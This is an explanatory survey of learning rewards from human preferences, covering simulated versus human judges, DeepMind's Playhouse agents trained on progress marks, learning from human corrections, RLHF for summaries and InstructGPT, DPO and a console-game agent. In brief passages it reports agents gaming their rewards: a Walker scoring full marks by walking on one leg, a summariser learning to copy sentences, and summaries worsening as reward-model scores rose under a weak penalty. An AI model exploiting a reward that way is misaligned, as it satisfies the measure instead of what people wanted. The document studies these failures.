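In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of questions to ten per task. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers. The program matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones that look similar to guess how a judge would compare thousands more pairs. Without these guesses, the same offline algorithm needed 50 to 100 simulated answers on walking and hopping tasks, and about 1,000 on robot-arm tasks, to do as well as it did with the written reward.

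Luu and colleagues compared answers from a simulated judge ("scripted" answers) with human answers on seven sets of recorded behaviour. The human answers for the walking and hopping robots came from the Preference Transformer project, and four people who didn't work in robotics supplied the rest. The table also includes a separate test in which the offline algorithm received a reward of zero at every step, so it learned nothing about the goal. The walking and hopping scores are on a normalised scale, and the others are percentage success rates.

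| Recorded behaviour | Zero reward | Human answers | Scripted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, half from an expert | 53.6 | 109.3 | 105.7 |
| Walker, from a partly trained agent | 19.4 | 59.4 | 66.3 |
| Walker, half from an expert | 100.7 | 90.8 | 108.1 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
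| Average | 54.2 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

Human answers did almost as well as scripted ones, and more than three-quarters of the difference comes from one dataset, the Walker data that came half from an expert. Without it, the averages would be 72.9 for human answers and 73.7 for scripted ones. On that dataset, the agent trained on human answers did worse than one that had no information about the goal and had just picked up the expert's walking from the data. Luu and colleagues don't explain the gap. People could be looking for something in a walk that the written reward doesn't measure, but with ten answers spread over thousands of pairs, two or three unusual choices could also cause the gap.

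The seven datasets also leave out a case that favours human answers. On recordings of the hopping robot from a partly trained agent, none of the methods worked with scripted answers, even in large quantities, so Luu and colleagues used human answers for that task in their main experiments. Including it would probably have narrowed or reversed the gap.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had no written reward to compare against. With five human answers, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, and in five without the guessed comparisons. With ten answers, it opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts, and in five without them.

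### When people overrule the number

Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to judge clips of a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's return above it to help with close comparisons, and the volunteers were supposed to avoid ties. With at most 400 answers, a residual reward model learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often.

In some pairs, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return, even though the returns were on the screen, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues give an example but don't report how often this happened. In the delivery game, by contrast, displaying partial returns had made people much more likely to follow them.

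Ratings show a similar mismatch between simulated and real judges. In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, from January 2026, eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips of a reaching arm, a hopping robot, or both. They could choose how many grades to use, and their scales ranged from 4 to 12 grades. They often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. The paper's simulated ratings do this only when the returns fall on either side of the boundary between two grades.

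The method in that paper, R4, doesn't need people to use the same scale. It takes one clip at each grade a person gave, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, who developed R4, take this as a sign that it can handle human variability. They also suggest that human ratings capture preferences missing from the written reward. Their test can support only the first claim, because they scored every agent by the written reward. If someone gave low grades to jerky hops and the robot learned to hop smoothly, the smoothness would not raise its score.

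### Scoring an agent by a reward that people don't share

B-Pref's main measure for the walking robots is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward. This is a sensible way to find faults in an algorithm, because researchers can repeat the test as often as they like, and a method that can't recover a reward someone has written down will probably also fail when nobody has written one.

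Scoring a robot against a written reward works less well as a measure of whether people got what they wanted. In the PEBBLE experiments, an agent trained on the standard written reward for the two-legged Walker earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 answers from the authors, the robot learned to walk on both. A simulated judge would not correct the one-legged walk, because its answers are based on the same reward, which gives that walk full marks. If the natural walk were a little slower and earned 950 points to the one-legged walk's 1,000, B-Pref's measure would give the robot that people prefer a score of 0.95, and a reader would conclude that the method had fallen slightly short.

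The Walker's reward covers posture and speed at each step, while "walk like a person" describes the whole movement. The more abstract a preference is, the more likely the written reward is to miss it, and the less useful a simulated judge is for testing whether an agent has learned it. Success rates have the same limitation. Cao and colleagues counted how often the window opened, so a robot that had learned the volunteers' dislike of clumsy movements would have scored no higher than one that hadn't.

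Researchers could instead show people unlabelled clips of two finished agents and ask which agent they would rather have. This needs far fewer answers than training does. If people really prefer one agent 65% of the time, a hundred independent choices will usually be enough to distinguish that from a coin toss.

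## Marking good and bad moments in five-minute episodes

A simulated judge needs a written reward, and some requests are too vague for anyone to write one. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of asking someone to put a ball close to a box. The ball is closest when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes an agent that learned to follow such requests. People watched recordings of five-minute episodes and marked the moments when the agent got closer to, or further from, doing what it had been asked.

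### Requests in a simulated house

The simulated house, called the Playhouse, has a new arrangement of rooms, furniture and toys in each episode. One player, the setter, types requests and questions into a chat. The other, the solver, carries out the requests and answers the questions. One setter asked the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

The agent first learned by imitation. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team collected almost three years' worth of play between pairs of people and trained an agent to copy the solvers. People who then gave it requests judged it successful more than 70% of the time, about three-quarters as often as a human solver. Without imitation, the agent would have moved at random and typed nonsense. But imitation gives every moment equal weight, even though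 grasping the right object matters more than the pauses around it.

For the 2022 study, people played the setter with imitation-trained agents, and raters watched the recordings from the solver's point of view. They could move back and forth through the video, which avoided the delay of live button presses. They marked a good moment when the solver completed a request or got closer to doing so, and a bad one when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck was good and wandering into another room was bad. The raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, or 14 per episode. Some episodes showed two people playing together, and in others a second person took over whenever the agent was failing.

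### Why the raters did not compare episodes

The team decided against asking people to choose between two episodes because the episodes had too little in common. The agent might be counting chairs in a pantry in one and building a tower in a bathroom in the other, so a preference would reveal little about how well the agent had done either task.

The researchers compared moments within one episode, where the house and the conversation are the same. They could have compared two episodes instead, starting both from the same arrangement of the house and asking the setter to have the same conversation twice. But long conversations soon diverge, and a physical robot's surroundings are hard to reset.

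Earlier work on a real robot arm also supports comparing moments within an episode. For *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues asked people to draw a curve of the robot's progress below each video. People largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often disagreed about the curve's overall scale, so the researchers trained their reward model mainly on how moments ranked within each episode.

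### From marks to a utility

The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model ("inter-temporal" means across time) treats a good mark as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it. A bad mark is the opposite preference. A neural network reads all the images and dialogue up to time t and produces a number, the utility U(t). For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the model assumes

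P(t₂ over t₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(t₁) − U(t₂))).

Training takes pairs of moments from the same episode, and the loss depends on the marks between them.

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only good ones | −log P(t₂ over t₁) |
| Only bad ones | −log P(t₁ over t₂) |
| None | C (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | The program skips the pair |

The third rule keeps the utility roughly level while nothing notable happens, and the constant C sets how strictly.

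Suppose someone asks the agent to put a blue cup on the kitchen table. The agent picks up the cup, carries it into the bathroom by mistake, then returns and puts it on the table. A trained model might give these utilities:

| Moment | What has just happened | Mark | Utility | Change |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | The request arrives | None | 0 | |
| 2 | The agent picks up the blue cup | Good | 2 | +2 |
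| 3 | It enters the bathroom | Bad | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | It puts the cup on the kitchen table | Good | 3 | +2.5 |

The model gives a probability of 0.88 that moment 2 is preferred to moment 1, 0.82 that moment 2 is preferred to moment 3, and 0.92 that moment 4 is preferred to moment 3. The program skips the other three pairs because each has both good and bad marks between its two moments. This episode therefore provides no direct evidence about whether holding the cup in the bathroom is better than not having picked it up, and the network has to learn that from other episodes.

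A rater can't mark one good moment as better than another, so finishing the task counts the same as picking up the cup. As with comparisons of clips, a larger gap in utility doesn't mean raters cared more.

### Why the reward is the change in utility

The team wanted the agent to make as much progress as possible over an episode, which they defined as the last utility minus the first. The reward for each step is therefore the change in utility during that step:

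r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t).

When these rewards are added up, every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. In the example, 2 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3, which is the last utility minus the first (3 − 0).

Rewarding changes in utility avoids the zero-point problem, since adding 10 to every utility leaves the changes the same. It also removes most of the incentive to go round in circles, which would have kept the virtual dogs in the garden. If the agent keeps picking up the cup and dropping it, each drop takes away what the last pick-up earned. The two may not cancel exactly, because the network takes the whole episode as input and may give the second pick-up a different utility from the first.

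The rewards add up exactly only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but the team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step. The 2021 agent received 3.75 observations a second. If each observation is a step, a reward's weight halves with about every 4.5 seconds of delay. Discounting encourages the agent to make progress quickly, and the trained agent did finish tasks faster than the imitation agent.

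Discounting could also make the agent short-sighted. Suppose the cup belongs on a high shelf and the agent has to fetch a box from another room to reach it. If raters tend to mark leaving the room as bad, the agent might lose 1.5 at once and gain 3 for success 20 seconds later, which is worth only about 0.14 after discounting. The Interactive Agents Team acknowledged a related risk, that an agent may avoid an action people often mark as a step backwards even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Continued imitation training probably helps, because it trains the agent to copy human solvers, who do fetch boxes.

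### Replaying the person's side

People couldn't play the setter for all of the agent's practice, so the team rebuilt the house from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's movements and messages while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored what the agent did.

The main limitation is that a replayed setter can't react to the agent. If the agent was told to put a ball in a box and replied "The white or the red one?", raters were supposed to mark the question as good. During a replay, the agent may ask the same question and never get an answer. The agent is also limited to practising requests that someone has already made.

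The team also trained a second agent to imitate setters. Solvers that practised with it did as well in live tests as those trained on replays. They did worse on recorded scenarios with difficult requests, but not on easier ones.

### Scripted tests and people

The team used six scripted tests, in which a program gave a simple instruction and checked the result. The agent trained on human marks did better than the imitation agent on all six, and it succeeded about twice as often on the test of putting one object next to another.

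The team also trained an agent directly on the rewards from these six scripted tests. It did well on them but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. In each scenario, the agent took over partway through a recording and people judged the result. Training on the scripted rewards did not teach the agent to handle the variety of things people ask for.

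Scripted tests can also give the wrong score. In 2021, the team found that a program checking for "blue" might reject "cyan", and that correcting the counting test afterwards could change its score by up to 30%. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) tested how closely three ways of ranking agents matched people's judgements during live play. The rank correlation was 0.46 for how well an agent predicted human actions, 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.81 for human ratings of recorded scenarios.

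In live play, the agent trained on human marks succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human rate (the paper also gives 92%). It did significantly better than the imitation agent, with larger gains on movement than on answering questions. The result applies to the kinds of request people chose, and the team had noticed that people give weaker agents slightly easier requests.

Repeating the whole process helped further with one type of task, building towers. The imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time. This rose to 57% after one round of marks and training and 72% after a second, compared with 61% for people. The human figure is low partly because some players struggled with the controls and some raters were strict. The method can keep improving an agent, but it takes considerable human time, as the two rounds needed 121,000 new episodes for this one task.

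### Learning from the moment someone steps in

Someone who grabs a robot's arm to stop it is also marking a bad moment. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald turned such corrections into preferences between moments. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes.

Each correction produces two kinds of preference:

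- **How the person corrected the robot.** The program divides the corrected movement and the rest of the robot's planned movement into 30 points each, and prefers each corrected point to the matching planned one.
- **When the person stepped in.** The program assumes that things were getting steadily worse until then, so it prefers each step before the correction to the next.

The program learns a separate value function V from each kind. V scores a moment using features such as the distance to the goal and how directly the arm is moving towards it. It uses the normal curve Φ in place of the Bradley–Terry formula:

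P(a over b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / 0.1).

The program calculates how well the preferences fit each of about 2,500 possible goal positions. It then adjusts V so that the true goal fits best. Training therefore requires someone to supply the true goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether V could identify the goal of a new correction, and how many seconds ahead it could predict one. Preferences about how people corrected the robot were particularly good for identifying the goal, and preferences about when people stepped in were best for predicting the correction. In preliminary tests, predictions based on when people stepped in were off by about 0.9 seconds on average. Combining the two value functions worked well for both tasks, including with people whose corrections the program had not seen. But every movement in the data ended in a correction, so the program predicted when someone would step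 in, not whether they would.

The assumption of steady decline is crude, since a robot may pick up the right shape before heading for the wrong hole. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried letting the value rise to a peak and then fall, but this did worse at both tasks. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), found that timing helps identify the goal early on but adds little once the robot's final release position is known.

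Timing also depends on what people think of the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected corrections from 60 people for *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Participants often let an incompetent robot make mistakes they should have corrected, and were more likely to correct a competent robot needlessly. A program that takes silence as approval would therefore learn the wrong thing in both cases.

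People may also step in late. If a driver brakes just before a car hits a tree, the car may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues look at a longer stretch before each intervention and ask people roughly how much error they had tolerated. If one person intervened after a stretch and someone at least as strict let another stretch pass, their program learns that the first was worse. This reduced crashes in simulated driving.

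Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used their learned values to train a robot. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) did train a real arm using interventions, though with a simpler comparison. When a person took over, the program ranked the person's action above the one the robot was about to take. The arm also received a reward of 1 for completing the task. After training, it pressed a bell in every trial, pushed a ball to a target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. Without reinforcement learning on the task reward, success with the bell fell to 34%. So far, interventions have helped robots learn a task whose goal someone has defined separately.

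### What a mark of progress presupposes

The Playhouse raters could mark progress only because the setter had already stated the goal. Picking up an orange duck is progress if the setter asked for the duck, but a mistake if the setter asked for the ball. To teach the reward model this, the team altered some recordings by swapping in a request from another episode or a different reply from the solver, and treated the results as bad examples. General reward models for robots also need a stated task to score progress.

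The request therefore supplies the more abstract part of the preference, and each mark covers one moment of carrying out the request. From many marks, the model can learn what people mean by "near" or "in a row" and apply it to new objects and rooms, but it doesn't learn which requests people would want to make. The marks can still express standards missing from the request. The researchers told raters to mark knocking over other objects as bad, so an agent can learn to be careful even if the setter asked only for the duck.

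Progress is also a poor measure of behaviour that has no end point. Cabi and colleagues note that people would find it hard to draw a progress curve for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for a task in which speed matters. A rater can mark a stumble, but two moments of steady walking are equally good, and neither is closer to completing a task.

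## Text replies compared with behaviour

The Playhouse raters always knew what the setter had asked for. People who judge a language model's replies also know what was asked, because they first read the prompt, the text that the model has to respond to. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the network that gives every possible token a probability. Formally, this is the same set-up as a robot clearing a table, and researchers who train language models adopted the Bradley–Terry formula almost unchanged, though they changed much of the rest.

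### From cheerful stories to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict text from the web. They showed people an excerpt from a book and asked them to choose the best of four continuations. Much of the work lies in reading the excerpt, so two extra continuations cost little. With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

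P(b) = exp r(x, y_b) / Σ exp r(x, yᵢ),

where x is the prompt, y₁ to y₄ are the replies, and r gives each reply a single score. After 5,000 answers, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text, and 86% when it was vivid description.

Summaries went less well. The model trained on 60,000 answers from labellers learned to copy whole sentences. People preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but slightly preferred those of a program that just copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. The researchers chose the same summary as the labellers only 46% of the time, though they agreed with each other 60% of the time.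 Chance agreement would be 25%.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit task and supervised the labellers much more closely. They answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and collected the answers in large batches. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The method has four steps:

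1. A language model learns to imitate the summaries that people wrote of their own posts.
2. Labellers read a post and two summaries, and choose the summary that would better convey the post to someone who can't read it.
3. A program fits a reward model to these choices.
4. A policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, trains the summariser to earn high scores.

The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the last three steps. The loss in step 3 is

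loss = − Σ log [1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)))],

where y_w is the summary the labeller chose and y_l is the other one. This is the usual loss for comparisons, with one score for the whole summary in place of a sum over steps.

In step 4 the summariser doesn't simply maximise r. Its reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model from step 1. If the new policy is 100 times as likely as the old one to write a certain summary, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has drifted from the old one. The penalty keeps the summaries similar to those that labellers have judged, and it stops the model from writing the same thing every time.

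Ziegler and colleagues give the best policy for this reward, which makes each reply's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose a post has only three possible summaries, with scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Summary | Score | Starting model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 0% |
| Main point only | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 2% |
| Main point and the question asked | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 98% |

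A small β is fine if the reward model's scores are accurate. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty by lowering β, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until labellers preferred summaries with lower scores from the reward model.

With a suitable penalty, the method produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounts for some of the gain. Correcting for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries by roughly five points, to about 65%. The team released 64,832 comparisons, which had taken thousands of hours of labelling.

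In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked the model's replies in sets of four to nine. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, which overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them with pairs from other prompts, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

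The contractors preferred replies from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT was also trained to imitate the contractors' example replies, so training on their rankings accounts for only part of the gain.

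### Two replies share a prompt

Any difference between two summaries of the same post comes from the summariser. Such pairs are easy to produce by giving the model the same post again. Clips of a robot often start in different situations, which makes them harder to compare fairly.

Comparing replies to the same prompt also leaves part of the reward undetermined. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If every summary of a sad post gets 10 extra points, the best summary of that post is still the best. The extra points do no harm because the summariser can't switch to a different post.

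Unlike a language model, a robot partly determines which situations it ends up in. If people only compared single actions from the same starting position, their answers would be consistent with a reward that gives 10 extra points for every step beside the dishwasher, and a robot trained on that reward might never leave. Comparing clips from different situations helps rule out such rewards. These comparisons are less fair, but they provide information about behaviour that isn't needed when training a language model.

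### A reply counts as one decision

Labellers judge a summary when it is finished. In Stiennon and colleagues' system, the reward model gives a score only at the last token, and the discount factor is 1, so early tokens count as much as late ones. Ouyang and colleagues call their task a bandit problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a reply and collects a reward, and then the episode ends.

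For the training algorithm, a reply still has many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook from August 2026, describes the usual practice as giving the reward model's score at the end of the reply and spreading the penalty over its tokens. The penalty for token t is about

β (log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)).

Language models write token by token, which Knox and colleagues describe as a common source of confusion. Writing this way is a means of picking one reply from an enormous number of possible ones, and the agent interacts with its environment, the person, only once the reply is complete. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) estimates the value of individual tokens and still uses the Reddit summaries as a test. Its method changes how the program searches for a good reply, but people still judge the complete reply.

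The dispute about partial return and regret does not matter here, because the two measures agree when both replies answer the same prompt. Suppose the best possible reply would score 5, and two actual replies score 4 and 2. Their regrets are 1 and 3, so the gap is 2 by either measure, since the best possible score is the same for both replies and cancels. It would not cancel if the prompts were different. A reply that scores 2 when nothing better was possible has a regret of 0, while a reply that scores 3 when 5 was possible has a regret of 2, so the first reply is better by regret and the second by partial return. In general, according to Knox and colleagues, the formulas agree if both clips start in the same situation, end the task, and involve no chance.

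Conversations don't meet this condition, because they rarely end after one reply. Hejna and colleagues note that people's real interactions with language models take several turns. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu for eight guests. One reply gives a menu, and another asks whether anyone has allergies. A labeller who compares only what each reply provides will choose the menu, although the question might lead to a better dinner.

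Training each reply as if the conversation ended there amounts to a discount of 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision. They suggest reading the learned score as an optimal advantage. Under this reading, the labeller has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and the model should give the highest-scoring reply at every turn, whatever the discount. The code stays the same. But this reading relies on labellers to think about what a question about allergies would lead to, and labellers paid to compare two replies may not do so.

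### Known rules and a world that answers back

When a language model chooses a token, its next situation is the old text plus that token. A program can therefore calculate the exact probability that the model would give any reply, including one written by a different model, and can generate as many replies as computing power allows. Ziegler and colleagues trained each of their models on two million episodes. When a robot serves drinks, its next situation depends on things like the weight of a glass, a wet tray or a guest reaching across, and nobody has a formula for these.

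The difference between text and behaviour also affects the person judging. A labeller can read every word that the reward model reads, but someone watching a clip sees only one camera angle and can't always tell skill from luck. In one case, a gripper appeared to grasp an object when it hadn't. In a conversation, the other person responds to what the model says, as an environment responds to an agent's actions. InstructGPT's training didn't include this response because each episode ended with the model's reply.

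### A competent start

The agents of 2017 started with random movements and had to learn the basics from people's first answers. GPT-2 could already write grammatical English, and training it on preferences mostly made it more likely to do things it could already do.

Starting from a competent policy didn't always reduce the number of human answers needed. The Reddit summaries took almost a hundred times as many as the 700 that taught simulated robots to move, because it is harder to tell a good summary from a mediocre one than to tell hopping from falling over. But when the starting policy already writes well, a penalty for moving away from it is useful, which it would not be for a robot that starts out twitching. In the story task, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

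The reward model has a head start too. Researchers build it from the language model itself, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. Stiennon and colleagues tested what their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters had learned:

| Test | Reward model | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefers a summary after a small edit to improve it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the edit also made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
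| Prefers the original to a version with people's roles swapped | 97.2% | Not given |
| Agrees with a labeller about summaries of news articles | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The reward model was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, yet it predicted labellers' choices between news summaries almost as well as one labeller predicts another's. This is good evidence that it had learned something more abstract than a preference for particular phrases. It could distinguish who did what to whom, which an Atari reward model starting from scratch could not have done. The second row shows that it also favoured longer summaries more than people did.

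### Direct preference optimisation

Since a reply is a single decision with a known probability, a program can skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best policy under the penalty,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all possible replies that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many replies to calculate Z. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

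r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt, which leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A))), where S(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose training has made the preferred reply three times as likely as under the starting model, and the other reply half as likely. With β = 1, the predicted odds are 3 / 0.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. With β = 0.1, the probability is only 0.54, so the same answer pushes the policy further from where it started. As with a reward model, each pair has less influence once the prediction matches the answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's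 text degenerate.

DPO is closely related to contrastive preference learning, which scores a clip by the log-probabilities of its actions. Hejna and colleagues show that their loss becomes DPO's if each clip is a single action, both clips start in the same situation, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy replaces the bonus for variety. The two losses look even more alike because the log-probability of a reply is also a sum, over its tokens. But the sum for a reply describes one decision, while each term in the sum for a robot's clip describes a separate decision with its own consequences, and interpreting that sum requires the regret model.

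On the Reddit task, GPT-4, as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and DPO's lead on Reddit was small. DPO's main attraction is that it is much simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to write new replies during training. This also means that the model gets no feedback on anything new it learns to write.

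### The same recipe for a character in a console game

Some of these differences might have little to do with text. A robot could also start from human examples and have people judge its whole performance at once. Jelley, Cao and colleagues tried this with Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024). A match begins on a small island, where the character appears at one of four nearby points and has to run to one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted a character that always used the pad they had chosen. The run takes a good player about ten seconds, and a character that presses buttons at random never gets there.

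The researchers trained a game-playing network in the same order of steps as a language model. The network first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from the images on the screen, much as GPT-2 learned from text on the web. It reached a jump pad 56% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 good runs, 100 to each pad, which raised this to 89%. A network trained only on the 300 runs failed about twice as often as the fine-tuned one and was worse at recovering after it strayed from the usual path.

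The synthetic preferences came from a program that ranked the chosen pad above the other two, any pad above none, and faster runs above slower ones. After about 100 comparisons, the reward model, built from the character's own network, predicted over 90% of these preferences on new runs. The program compared every pair in a set of runs, so 100 comparisons require only about 15 runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label them in under an hour. Unlike the program, though, a person would sometimes make mistakes or disagree with the ranking rule.

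Finally, the character practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play. The reward model scored each episode after it ended, and the algorithm made every action in a high-scoring episode more likely, without discounting the score for earlier actions.

| | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | Console game, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | Imitates human text | Imitates human play |
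| What the judge compares | Clips of under two seconds | Whole summaries | Whole runs |
| Where they start | Often in different situations | Same post | One of four nearby points |
| When the reward arrives | At every step | At the end | At the end |
| Penalty for drifting | None | Yes | None |
| Who answers | People or a program | People | A program |

The character learned to use the left pad consistently, even with the reward model that had seen only 100 comparisons. With the right pad as the goal, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after a day of practice. Only 1% of the fine-tuned character's successful runs to the right pad had started from the two right-hand points, so in the half of episodes that began there, it almost never did anything worth rewarding. The researchers fixed this by having the character imitate the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest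 before it began practising. It then learned to use the right pad reliably in the same amount of time.

This suggests that designers can also choose a competent start, a single score at the end and no discount when training behaviour. They can use a drift penalty too. Jelley and colleagues tried one but didn't need it, probably because they retrained only the last layer of the network. The problem with the right pad can also occur in text, since training can't reinforce good replies to a prompt if the language model never gives any.

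The speed of the environment does matter, because the game runs in real time and a day of practice gave the character less than 1% of the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues' models had. The task was also as similar to a text reply as a game task can be, because it was short and ended at the jump pad, and nothing that happened afterwards counted. The experiment doesn't show that one score at the end would be enough for clearing a table, where that score would have to be divided among hundreds of movements over ten minutes.

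### Language-model practice in 2026

People still compare replies in 2026, but they are no longer the only source of preferences. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says people usually answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which training often reduces to a choice between A and B. In a conversation, people normally judge only the last reply. If they judge every reply, the conversation continues with the one they chose, and the program can make each turn a separate training prompt. This keeps the one-step treatment that Knox and colleagues object to.

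Developers try to collect judgements of replies written by the model they are training, or a closely related one, for much the same reason that Christiano and colleagues kept asking questions throughout training. A modest contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and the answers arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Many teams therefore use AI models as judges instead. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies developing the latest models knows how they divide the work between human and AI judges.

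A program can also create preference pairs without a judge. For a mathematics problem, it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. For a request such as a poem in which every sentence starts with G, it can prompt a model once with that condition and once without it, then label the first poem as the better reply to the full request.

When a program can check the answer, developers can use the result as the reward instead of using preferences. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. They argue that human feedback is still necessary for work such as customer service and teaching, where reliable checks are hard to write.

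Kim and colleagues also bring regret back into text. Language models now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a judge may have to compare two unfinished chains. Neither has produced an answer yet, so neither has earned any reward, but a reader may see that one is heading for a solution and the other for a dead end. This is the delivery van again. Their method, RePO, scores a step by its regret,

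V*(reasoning so far) − Q(reasoning so far, next step),

where V* assumes the best possible continuation, and Q assumes that the model that wrote the chain will continue it in its usual way. As in DPO, the program can express this through the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

They report consistent gains on mathematics and on sets of human preferences, which support the algorithm. A better mathematics score doesn't test the claim that people judge reasoning by regret, which relies on general findings in psychology about how people imagine outcomes and alternatives. But the point about unfinished chains holds even if people look ahead in some other way, because neither chain ends the task, so the value of what follows still affects the comparison.

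### Does "preference" mean the same thing in both settings?

Ouyang and colleagues present their work as an application of the method that Christiano and colleagues developed for robots and Atari games. On this view, a preference is a choice between two things a model has done, and the same formula applies whether they are video clips or paragraphs. Jelley and colleagues' results support the engineering side of this view.

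Knox and colleagues agree that "preference" means the same thing in both settings, but think most researchers have misread it in both by assuming that people judge by partial return rather than regret. The difference between the two readings doesn't show in single replies, which may be why language models became so capable without anyone settling the question.

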